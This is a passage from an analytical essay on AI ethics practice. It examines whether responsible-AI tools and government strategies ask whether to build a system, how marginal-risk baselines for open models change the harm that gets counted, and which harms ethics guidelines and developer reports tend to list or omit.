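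Some of the fourteen tools are well known. The US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist both cover all nine stages. Microsoft's Community Jury, which brings affected people in to deliberate about a product, was the only validated tool that involved them at the value proposition stage.

The 17.1% may overstate or understate the share of tools that raise the question of whether to build. It may be too high because a tool can address the first stage without allowing "no" as an answer. One of the examples that Kuehnert and colleagues place there helps a company align its *deployment strategy* with its corporate responsibility goals, which takes deployment for granted. It may be too low because they left out tools written for governments and policymakers, and public bodies may be more likely to ask whether to build. *A Scoping Study of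 Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) lists only two tools in its collection for the stage at which a team formulates the problem, and one of them helps public agencies review systems they are thinking of buying. Kawakami and colleagues' guidebook, which does ask whether to build, also came out of work with public agencies.

Only 18.3% of the validated tools were for an organisation's leaders, while 78% were for developers. This may matter more than the 17.1%, because developers seldom decide whether a system should be built.

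### Governments and later documents

Governments leave the question out on a larger scale. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, read the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them from 2017 to 2020. They identified the themes in each document and how they fitted together, and found much the same story in all four countries. The strategies first present AI as a historic force that is already on its way, then present adopting it as a necessity because of international rivalry. A German strategy warns that "the fast beat the slow", and the US Department of Defense wrote that without AI its systems would become "irrelevant to the defense of our people". The strategies acknowledge that the outcome is uncertain only after this, when national leaders offer to steer AI's development. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent,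 since leaders could do little to steer an unstoppable force.

The four governments all described AI as inevitable, but they still had to choose what it would be for. Germany stressed manufacturing, France health and clean transport, the first Trump administration free markets, and China public order and monitoring. The shared premise therefore settled much less than the strategies implied.

Bareis and Katzenbach worry that public money makes such choices hard to reverse, because officials come under pressure to deliver the future they promised. They quote Julia Powles's complaint that the goal is always to fix AI systems and never to use "a different system or no system at all". This describes the strategies fairly, but they are weak evidence of what a government would refuse, because officials write them to promote AI, and a state can fund AI in general while banning a particular use.

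More recent studies suggest that the pattern persists in some places but not in others. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, and finds "AI is inevitable" among the assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", yet argued that trying to pause its development was unfeasible. The study also attributes the assumption to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while acknowledging that he never states it. The evidence in his case is mixed, because he proposed at his 2023 hearing that a government agency should license the most capable models, and such an agency could also refuse licences.

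*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, draws on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao to argue that the company's executives talk about safety mainly in terms of catastrophe and deflect attention from nearer problems such as lost jobs. This may well narrow the list of harms, but companies have also gone further in writing down when they would stop for catastrophic risks than for any others. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the study's example of the catastrophic framing, is a frontier safety framework. Greene and colleagues' conclusion therefore no longer holds for every kind of ethics document. It still holds for a product like Meta's Name Tag, which could identify every stranger on a train and still fall far below the thresholds set for risks such as biological weapons.

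### How the debate on genetic engineering narrowed

As with AI, experts on at least one earlier technology came to discuss methods more than purposes. In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John H. Evans argues that Americans debating human genetic engineering once argued about what the technology was for, but later took its ends as given and argued about the means. Ritola's review of the book summarises the complaint: the public no longer debates the ethical nature of genetic engineering, "only how to use it".

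Two other reviews describe how Evans thinks this happened. In the 1960s and early 1970s, some geneticists spoke of improving human beings. Theologians regarded what people ought to become as their subject and objected, the public grew worried, and legislators considered limits on research. According to *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?* (Wolpe, 2003), the scientists responded by "thinning out" their claims until the only stated goal was to relieve suffering, which hardly anyone opposes. *Squelching moral debate* (Lammers, 2002) explains that they also preferred advisory commissions to regulators because the commissions could not constrain them. Bioethicists joined these commissions and became skilled at arguing about the best means to an agreed end, which suited the commissions.

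Evans based this on a systematic analysis of writing on the subject from 1958 to 1995, along with documents and interviews from a government commission and a Methodist one. In a summary of his research for the Louisville Institute, also titled *Playing God?*, he reports early findings that religious arguments had declined, as had whole types of secular argument. These included deontological arguments, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and which red lines usually rest on. He also argues that the debate did not have to narrow, and that particular people narrowed it because it served their interests.

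Wolpe, himself a bioethicist, admires the book but thinks that Evans's definition of a bioethicist partly produced his result. Evans doesn't count people who argue about ultimate ends as bioethicists. This excludes Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom most of the field regards as founders, and Leon Kass, whom President George W. Bush had chosen to chair his bioethics commission. Lammers notes that Evans's data stop before that commission, some of whose members did raise questions of purpose. If Lammers is right, a president could widen the official debate again by appointing different people.

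Wolpe's other objection is that public commissions in a liberal democracy perhaps shouldn't settle ultimate ends, since citizens can argue about those in newspapers, in churches and at work. This division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody has the power to act when citizens decide against a technology, but advisory bodies are designed without that power.

The parallel with AI is suggestive, though the evidence for AI is thinner. Greene and colleagues found experts discussing means much as Evans describes, but they studied only published texts, so they cannot show, as Evans tries to, that anyone steered the discussion toward means to avoid regulation.

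### Guidance for people who have already decided

Someone who writes design guidance could reply that critics fault it for omitting a question that belongs in a different document. People don't fault building regulations for leaving out whether a town needs another hotel, because a planning authority decides that. Likewise, a data science team with an approved project needs help measuring error rates, and filling its checklist with questions the team has no power to answer would make the checklist worse.

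This defence works well for any single toolkit. It works less well for the statements that Greene and colleagues read, because a declaration on behalf of "all human beings" has a much broader scope than a manual for an approved project. The defence also assumes there is a planning authority. Company leaders may decide what to build by other means, such as a business case or a legal review, but those exist mainly to protect the company. If few documents help leaders weigh the public's interest at that point, they may never ask whether building a system would serve the public.

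Design work also produces evidence about whether to build. A team may learn only during testing that it cannot reduce false accusations to a tolerable level. Guidance for builders could easily allow for this by stating when the team must send the project back to whoever approved it. That would not address every objection. Chappidi and Singh sort the ethical concerns behind abandoned systems into three groups: the effects of deploying a system, the way people make it, and the purpose it serves. Testing can reveal a good deal about the first two. But someone who objects to building weapons will not change their mind because a weapon passed its tests, so somebody has to hear that objection before the design work starts.

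### The charge that "responsible use" is untenable

Design guidance also has critics who think that it concedes far too much. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, argue that people who admit the harms of AI but want to leave room for responsible use are trying to hold an "untenable middle ground". Emily Bender is a linguist and Decca Muldowney a journalist, and both are prominent critics of what they call AI hype. They list six habits that they often meet in such people:

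- taking criticism of the technology as criticism of themselves
- invoking vulnerable people whom it might help
- accusing critics of hypocrisy, for example because they fly or eat meat
- complaining about the critics' tone
- citing scientific breakthroughs without checking which technology produced them
- trusting themselves to use safely what they consider dangerous for others

Most of these habits have little bearing on whether responsible use is possible, since a defensive person can still be right. The appeal to vulnerable people is a real argument, and Bender and Muldowney answer only part of it. They say that a genuine need does not show that a product meets it or that the product's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This is true, but the need doesn't show the opposite either, so someone would have to examine the particular product. Their point about self-trust is better. A user who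 says that she checks every output can't easily know what she missed. But she could ask a colleague to recheck a sample, so the point supports testing the tool at least as much as giving it up.

Their deeper objection is to the companies. They write that anyone who defends a responsible use ends up "carrying water" for bad actors who are pushing AI into every part of life. That might justify a boycott, but a boycott would apply to a company's best products as much as its worst, however carefully people used them. This argument is about whom to do business with, and a reader who judges the companies less harshly has no reason to accept it.

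Bender and Muldowney also concede more than their title suggests. They advise people to stop treating "AI" as a single thing, and they accept that optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, is useful and has served data reporters for years. Some uses are therefore acceptable once people consider the technologies separately. People cannot justify approving or refusing everything called "AI" on the basis of one good or bad example.

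They are more convincing when they suggest asking anyone who wants to use a chatbot what need it fills and how else that need might be met. Kuehnert and colleagues assign similar questions to the value proposition stage, which most of the tools they reviewed skip. The second question is harder because the answer depends on what the chatbot is compared with.

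## How the comparison baseline changes the harm that is counted

To say how much harm a system does, reviewers have to compare two situations and subtract:

*counted harm = harm if the company deploys − harm in the baseline*

A company will either deploy a system or not, so reviewers have to estimate what would happen in at least one of those cases. Two reviewers can agree on everything the system would do and still disagree about whether it would do any harm, because they disagree about what would happen without it.

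### An invented voice-cloning service

Suppose a company plans to sell a service that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Some customers will use it to phone people, pretend to be their relatives and ask for money. If the company were the only seller, these calls would cause 100 units of harm. Suppose also that a less careful rival is working on a similar service, which would cause 120 units if it were the only one available.

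| What the reviewers assume | Harm if the company deploys | Harm in the baseline | Counted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would offer the service | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The rival is certain to enter unless the company takes the market first | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| The rival has an even chance of entering unless the company takes the market first | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The rival is certain to enter, and both services would operate | 180 | 120 | 60 |

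The first row gives the *absolute risk*, measured against a world in which nobody deploys such a system. The other rows give versions of the *marginal risk*, which is the risk the company adds to the risk from other people's systems and tools. With the second row's baseline, the company can report that its launch would prevent 20 units of harm, and a reviewer who accepts that baseline has no reason left to object.

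If the rival has a probability *p* of entering, and the company would displace that rival, the counted harm is 100 − 120*p*. This reaches zero when *p* is about 0.83. Showing that the rival will probably enter is therefore not enough, because at 70% the reviewers should still count 16 units of harm.

In the last row, both services would operate side by side, so the company's launch adds harm even if the rival is certain to enter. The claim that "someone else will do it anyway" covers only whether the rival will enter. To justify the −20 figure, the company must also show that its own launch would keep the rival out.

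Reviewers also need to estimate the chance that the rival enters *if the company holds back*, which may differ from its chance of entering as things stand. A rival that is building only because the company is building might stop, while another might speed up to take the company's place.

Benefits need to be measured against the same baseline as harms. The service might also restore a familiar voice to people who have lost theirs through illness. If the rival would do that too, the company can't count the whole benefit while counting only the difference in harm.

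### Two companies that each count zero

Suppose that serving a market would cause 100 units of harm, whichever of two companies did it. Each expects the other to go ahead, so each compares 100 units with 100 and counts zero harm from its own deployment. Their arithmetic is correct, and each may be right about the other. But if both held back, they would avoid all 100 units. Neither company's review includes that figure, and more careful measurement wouldn't reveal it, because neither company asks what would happen if both abstained.

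Courts have faced a similar problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) describes a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had taken precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable, because otherwise nobody would be liable for the death. Whether the same reasoning would apply to AI companies is uncertain, and the paper doesn't include a full legal analysis.

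### The dispute over open models

Marginal risk became a standard term in AI policy through an argument about open models. An open (or open-weight) model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can't take the weights back or see what people do with them, and by late 2023 some policymakers were considering restrictions. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argued that the critical question was marginal risk, meaning how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models or older technologies such as search engines. For example, studies had warned that language models could provide dangerous information about bioweapons without acknowledging that the same information was on Wikipedia.

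Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a procedure with six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
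6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps, one for each kind of misuse, and judged six incomplete. A study of voice-cloning scams, for instance, discussed how openness might help scammers but made little direct comparison with closed models or other technologies. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong.

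They also applied the procedure to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of software that finds security flaws automatically to be low, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models made them easy for people with no skill to produce, and users could get around any safeguards. They therefore still counted some added harm, even though an older tool could be used for the same purpose.

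The finding about security flaws is from early 2024 and rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models have become much more capable since. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an open model now matches a leading closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks the institute uses to test hacking ability. Anyone citing the 2024 result today would have to redo the comparison.

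Kapoor and colleagues were mainly asking whether the law could fairly treat open models more strictly than closed ones, so closed models were the obvious baseline. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, used the same approach in its 2024 report on open models. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies, and from open models already released. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and several civil society groups had all urged it to focus on marginal risk.

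Whether to release a particular model is a different question. NTIA warned that its test does not mean it is wise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. Kapoor and colleagues likewise called their procedure "not a complete framework for making release decisions", partly because it leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and the downsides of withholding it. Companies have since applied this comparison to release decisions anyway. Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies that, by October 2025, had safety frameworks referring explicitly or implicitly to the risk their models add beyond that of competitors' models.

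### A baseline that rises with every release

NTIA compares a new model with models already released, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and small increases in risk can add up without any model failing the test. If reviewers approved any model that added less than 10 units of risk to what was already available, twenty models in a row could each add 5 units and pass, raising the total by 100.

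Alaga and Chen distinguish two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Against a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and recommended that developers state it and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high. Developers had still not settled on a shared baseline by the time of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

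The best defence of a moving baseline concerns competition. According to the *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, fixed historical standards are clear and consistent but could hold back development if other developers proceed with weaker safeguards. This may be true, but it is a reason to accept a risk and doesn't affect the size of the risk. A company could measure its model against a 2023 baseline, report the full increase in risk, and then argue that competition justifies it. Readers could judge that argument for themselves, which they can't do if the reported figure leaves out the risk that competitors' models already pose.

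The AI researcher David Krueger wants to drop the concept of marginal risk altogether. In a post titled *marginal risk is bs*, he imagines a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its managers learned that another laboratory was just as careless, that wouldn't make their own conduct acceptable. He also points out that a developer can keep its marginal risk small by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed, and that ten developers who each add 1% a month add about 10% between them.

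Krueger's arithmetic was less secure when he argued that, because there are only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose there are three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making such a system safe, and that the first to build one determines the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, far less than one-third of the total.

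Krueger accepted the correction, but the example supports his position more than the commenter's. Each of the three developers can truthfully report that it adds less than 3 points, for a total of less than 9, yet if all three stopped, they would remove all 89. As the number of developers grows, each one adds less, and marginal risk becomes a worse guide to their combined effect.

### When other people's systems belong in the baseline

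Some decisions are about what a system adds, so Krueger is too quick to dismiss the whole idea. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) considers an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody knows how many mistakes the old process makes, since the correct answers arrive years later or never. The organisation then can't measure the absolute risk of either option, but it may still be able to compare them. The old process is a fair baseline here because the organisation controls it and will keep using it if it rejects the AI system.

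Comparing a model with what is already available also makes sense for public information, because withholding a model that only repeats an encyclopaedia doesn't remove the encyclopaedia. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same allowance for abilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow, because people can later retrain an open model and weaken its protections.

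The baseline becomes circular when it consists of decisions that other companies are making by the same reasoning. An open developer may point to closed models that are just as dangerous, while a closed developer points to the open ones. Reviewers can check for this by asking whether the baseline would still be there if every company that relies on it held back. Wikipedia would be, and so would a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A rival's planned launch would not. Even a service that is already running might not be, because its owner can switch it off. (The test comes too late for a downloaded model, of course. Its developer may have released it on a circular argument, and everyone else now has to treat it as a fact.)

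The harm counted also depends on whose systems the baseline includes. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A post-AI baseline has nearly the opposite effect because it includes the most dangerous models available, so the worst product on the market makes all the others look better. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

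A company that matches a rival's dangerous product will often add harm, even though the rival's product is already available. According to Williams and colleagues, the total risk of misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. The last condition is unlikely to hold, since two models can have complementary strengths. Accidents are a simpler case, because if one chatbot gives people harmful health advice, a second that does the same will reach more people.

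The number of users also matters for Meta's Name Tag. Few people will assemble their own face recognition tool, as the Harvard students did, so a feature built into millions of pairs of glasses would add a great deal of harm even if it could do no more than the students' version.

### How soon a rival would follow

A rival that is certain to arrive may still arrive late, in which case the invented company prevents some harm by holding back. Suppose that voice-cloning scams work for two years, after which people have learned not to trust a voice on the phone. Over that time the company's service causes 100 units of harm and the rival's causes 120, which is 5 a month if the harm is spread evenly. A rival that starts three months late has 21 months left, in which it causes 105 units, so the counted harm of the company's launch rises from −20 to −5. With a delay of four months the counted harm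 is zero, and with six months it is 10. The company can therefore claim that its launch prevents harm only if the rival would start less than four months late.

This assumes that the scams stop working on a fixed date. If people learn to distrust voices only after two years of being cheated, the rival will have two years of successful scams whenever it starts, so the delay postpones the harm without reducing it. Postponement still helps if banks or governments use the time to prepare.

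*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open AI models in general take to catch up with closed ones. It takes each major open model's score on an index that combines many tests, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

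Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. The gap at release is more useful to a company estimating how soon others would match a model it holds back. That gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports an average of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. For hacking ability, Barry reports a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten on tests with private ones. This may be because some open models have trained on the public questions,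 in which case the private tests are the better guide.

These estimates range from about two months to ten months. In the voice-cloning example, a two-month delay would give a counted harm of −10, and a ten-month delay would give 30. So even a reviewer who is certain that a worse rival will come can't tell from these general estimates whether the launch would do harm or prevent it.

The figures are also an imperfect measure of how quickly a rival would catch up. They compare open models with the best closed ones, but a company's quickest follower may be another closed developer. They also reflect a period when the leading companies did release their models. If followers learn from those releases, they would take longer to match an unreleased model. Even with a model that scores high enough, a rival to Name Tag would still have to build a product, including glasses that people want to wear.

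A company that wants to subtract a rival's harm from its own could look for evidence closer to its market. It could check whether the rival has announced a release date and how often the rival has met such dates. If another company has withdrawn a similar product, it could also find out how many of that product's customers moved to a competitor and how many stopped using such products. When customers stopped, no rival replaced the harm that their use had caused.

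## Which kinds of harm get listed and measured

Whatever baseline reviewers choose, a harm they don't list counts as zero. Which harms they list depends partly on which ones they can do something about.

Suppose a bank wants an AI system to answer its customers' phone calls, and its reviewers can recommend changes to the system but can't reject it. They list wrong answers, trouble with some accents, and leaks of account details, all of which engineers can work on. Then someone adds that 2,000 call-centre workers will lose their jobs. The only change to the system that would help them is making it worse at answering calls, and every improvement on the other items makes it a better substitute for the staff. The entry on jobs will therefore look the same at every review. A sensible chair will eventually drop it from the agenda because the meeting can't act on it, and the next team will copy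 a template without it.

None of these people acted in bad faith, but their list now includes only harms that a design change can reduce. A later reader who sees every item resolved may conclude that the system is harmless.

As a rough rule, such a list will leave out harms that would remain even if the system worked exactly as its makers intended. Surveillance, job loss and concentrated power would remain, unlike errors, bias and leaks, and could well get worse, because people use a good system more than a bad one. Energy use and dependence are mixed cases. Engineers can cut the electricity that each answer takes, but cheaper answers may lead people to ask for more. A companion chatbot can remind its users to log off, but some will depend on it because they enjoy talking to it.

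"Design" can also include choosing what kind of system to build. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) has a table matching types of harm with five classes of AI system. It links chatbots built on large language models strongly to every type, including labour harms, concentrated power and environmental damage, and links systems built for one task less strongly to those three. These links are judgements rather than measurements, and they support the paper's argument for building other kinds of system. If the table is roughly right, a company can reduce these harms by design provided it hasn't yet settled what kind of product to build, but the bank had already settled this when its reviewers became involved.

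### Face recognition and darker skin

The debate over accuracy in face recognition shows what a narrow list of harms can achieve and what it leaves out. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, once had to wear a white mask for face-detection software to detect her face. In early 2018, an audit she co-wrote found that commercial tools that guess gender from photographs were least accurate for women with darker skin. That June, Microsoft announced that it had reduced its error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Its engineers had collected more varied training images, revised the test images, and improved the classifier. One of its researchers called this mainly a technical challenge.

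A retest that August confirmed the improvement. The gap in error rates between the groups Microsoft's tool served best and worst had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5. Amazon's tool, which the original audit had not covered, got the gender of 31% of darker-skinned women wrong. Measuring the harm and naming the companies responsible seems to have led them to fix it, which is a good reason to care about what reviewers measure.

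*Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) asks whose interests accurate identification would serve. Hassein, who wants to abolish police and prisons, was thinking of surveillance cameras. He cited research that half of American adults were in a face recognition database used by law enforcement, and noted that Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. He reasoned that if the people who run such systems at scale will mostly use them against Black communities, those communities gain nothing by becoming easier to recognise. They might even be protected for a time by software that fails to recognise them. Greene and colleagues quote a related point from the sociologist Alondra Nelson, that companies risked confusing inclusion in "more 'diverse' surveillance systems" with justice.

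Hassein's point about cover holds only when face recognition fails to match a person, which may protect them. It can also match them to somebody else, which may get them arrested for something they didn't do. US government tests in 2019 found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A biased system is therefore dangerous to the people Hassein wants to protect. But he also suggested demanding that police be forbidden to use the technology, and a ban would prevent false matches as well as true ones. Making face recognition more accurate probably helps if police will use it regardless, but it is no reason to give up on a ban if one is possible. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether not deploying the technology is realistic.

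Collecting new training images to improve accuracy can itself do harm. Google reportedly sought out people with dark skin for face scans, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes data collectors who paid Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta with five-dollar Starbucks gift cards. Malkia Cyril, a campaigner quoted by MediaJustice, replied that nobody should try to make such an invasive system more accurate.

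Powles (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that fixing bias recruits designers into "perfecting vast instruments of surveillance" and that the whole subject distracts people from more pressing questions. It may distract some people, but civil liberties campaigners also cited the 2018 audit when they asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police. In June 2020, after large protests for racial equality, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress had passed a law. IBM and Microsoft had by then greatly reduced the errors that the audit found, so accuracy can't have been their only reason. However, a campaign that relies only on error rates loses its argument once engineers have reduced them.

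### A lethal system that passes its checks

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satirical research paper that takes this worry to an extreme. It describes a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that grinds old people into food, or "mulches" them. The company's software finds people with few social ties, picks out those who look over 60, and sends drones to fetch them. The researchers in the story check the software for fairness, accountability and transparency, three standards prominent in AI ethics at the time, and help the company do better on each.

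The engineers start with fairness. In a test on 900 images, the software marks 44.6% of white men who are not transgender for mulching, but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the groups the software had overlooked, and the rates for all groups now fall between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white men is unchanged, so the company has made the system fairer by marking more people in other groups for mulching.

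To make the system accountable, the drone now gives each person ten seconds to object and passes anyone who does to a human operator. Relatives may appeal within 30 days. The company can't bring anyone back, but it will supply another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind its decision, such as how many birthday cards the person received. Near the end, the researchers admit that a critic might say the real problem is that "they're making people into sausage", and accuse them of treating every moral problem as one of implementation.

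The satire shows that a system can pass all three checks and still be monstrous, but it can't show how often real reviewers make the mistake of approving one. Keyes and colleagues needed a purpose that every reader would reject, and the law usually prohibits such purposes already. Logan-Nolan Industries commits murder, which is illegal, so a defender of the three checks could say that nobody designed them to catch it. This defence is weaker for a product such as Name Tag, which many people find objectionable even though its purpose is legal in many places.

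*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) updates the joke, with Keyes and Hutson again among the writers. The paper is a satire of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI models reflect the differing values of different communities. Customers can choose Dignity-First Mulching or Faith-Based Mulching. The number of people to mulch is one of the model's inputs, so a community's values can affect only who is mulched. The fictional researchers note that if a community opposes mulching altogether, a model that reflected its values would produce a result "which we never want". They also thank the AI field for making "deployment inevitability" a normal ethical argument.

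Hong and colleagues say in a note that they don't consider all alignment work evil. Their formula is still useful to look for in real frameworks, where the fixed input might be a launch date or a sales target that the reviewers can't change.

### What ethics guidelines mention

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines from governments, companies, researchers and others. He counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, except in documents so short that they consist of brief mentions. These are some of his counts:

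| Issue | Guidelines that cover it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Transparency | 16 |
| Common good, sustainability and well-being | 16 |
| Human oversight and auditing | 12 |
| Future of employment and workers' rights | 9 |
| Military use and the AI arms race | 8 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 3 |
| Hidden costs, such as labelling work, content moderation and energy | 2 |

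Hagendorff noted that the most common issues in the guidelines are those that have, or could have, technical fixes. There are software tools for measuring bias and mathematical methods for protecting privacy, but no comparable tool for the low wages of people who label training data. He also found that hardly any guidelines covered political abuse such as automated propaganda, and that none covered corporate funding of university research.

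His counts fit the idea that people list the problems they can fix, with one large exception. Sixteen guidelines cover the common good, sustainability and well-being, for which nobody has a technical fix. Perhaps such broad aims are easy to endorse because they don't require anyone to do anything specific. Several guidelines praise AI's contribution to a sustainable society, but almost none mention the mining, electronic waste and electricity use that AI involves.

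Concern about these harms may also have come first and led to the fixes. Many countries had privacy and discrimination laws long before these guidelines, and those laws gave companies a reason to build tools for both. Hagendorff prefers another explanation, that AI ethics reflects a male habit of treating moral problems as calculations. He points out that the reports that paid most attention to social context came from AI Now, a research institute led by women. But AI Now has no product to launch, which could explain its reports equally well. It also wrote four of the 22 guidelines, so the sample is less varied than it looks. The sample leaves out documents not in English and most company policies.

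Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) used a larger sample and a better test in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*. They collected 112 documents from 25 countries, all dated between January 2016 and July 2019, and scored each on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention, and 2 for a substantive discussion. Two people scored every document separately and then resolved their disagreements. A one-sentence principle in a one-page code could receive a 2, so companies did not score lower for writing short documents.

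Company documents tended to stress problems that seem to have technical fixes, such as biased algorithms and a lack of transparency. Governments gave more attention to unemployment and economic growth. Non-governmental organisations, which here include universities and professional bodies, covered the widest range of topics, including misinformation. Governments and non-governmental organisations also discussed law more and consulted more people while drafting than companies did.

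Bareis and Katzenbach found that national AI strategies presented the technology as unstoppable, yet governments still wrote about unemployment. A belief in inevitability therefore doesn't by itself remove job losses from the list of harms. Governments have remedies that a product team lacks, such as retraining schemes and unemployment benefits, so they can discuss job losses without considering whether to do without the technology. This suggests that people tend to list harms for which they have some remedy short of stopping, which usually means a design change for a product team and can mean public spending for a government.

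Schiff and colleagues suggest a simpler reading, that each sector writes about what it considers its own responsibility. Governments have long been responsible for employment, and a software company's customers want to know whether the software is biased. The two readings are hard to tell apart because organisations tend to have remedies for what they are responsible for. Schiff and colleagues also report in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) that documents from every sector rarely covered the psychological effects of AI, which neither reading explains. Companies could have treated those effects as a design problem and governments as a health problem, but apparently few did. That may have been an oversight typical of the years before millions of people used chatbots as companions.

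### What developers measure and report

A guideline is easy to write, so what developers measure is better evidence of what they take seriously. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each topic, a report scored from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for one detailed enough to understand properly.

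Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies averaged 2.64. Some of that gap comes from how the sample was chosen, because outside studies were included only if they evaluated at least one of the seven topics, while developers' reports were included because there was a model, whatever they evaluated. The differences between topics are more revealing. Sensitive content received the most consistent attention, while only 8.06% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

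If developers measured whatever they could fix by design, they should be reporting a good deal about bias and energy. They used to report more. Meta described its evaluations of bias in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its latest. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. (Bias scores jump around from quarter to quarter, and rose again at the end of the period, so that decline is less certain.)

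Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. A third said that businesses worry about toxic output because it can damage their reputation, and worry less about bias. One interviewee said that companies often run evaluations only when these help sell the product, affect business figures, or are legally required. The sample is small and the interviewees didn't have to prove their claims, but their accounts match the scores. They suggest a second filter, in which companies measure harms that could embarrass them or drive customers away, and stop publishing figures that might do so.

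The list of seven topics also leaves out effects on people and society, including trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, which appear in the longer scheme it comes from. Reuel and colleagues excluded these effects because they depend on how people use a model, and a developer often can't assess them before release. This makes sense for a study of what developers report, and Reuel and colleagues wanted more scrutiny of developers. But it means that even this large study doesn't show whether anyone is measuring job losses or dependence. Researchers who have no wish to protect deployment can still narrow the list of harms if they include only what can be measured when a model comes out.

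### Other reasons for leaving a harm out

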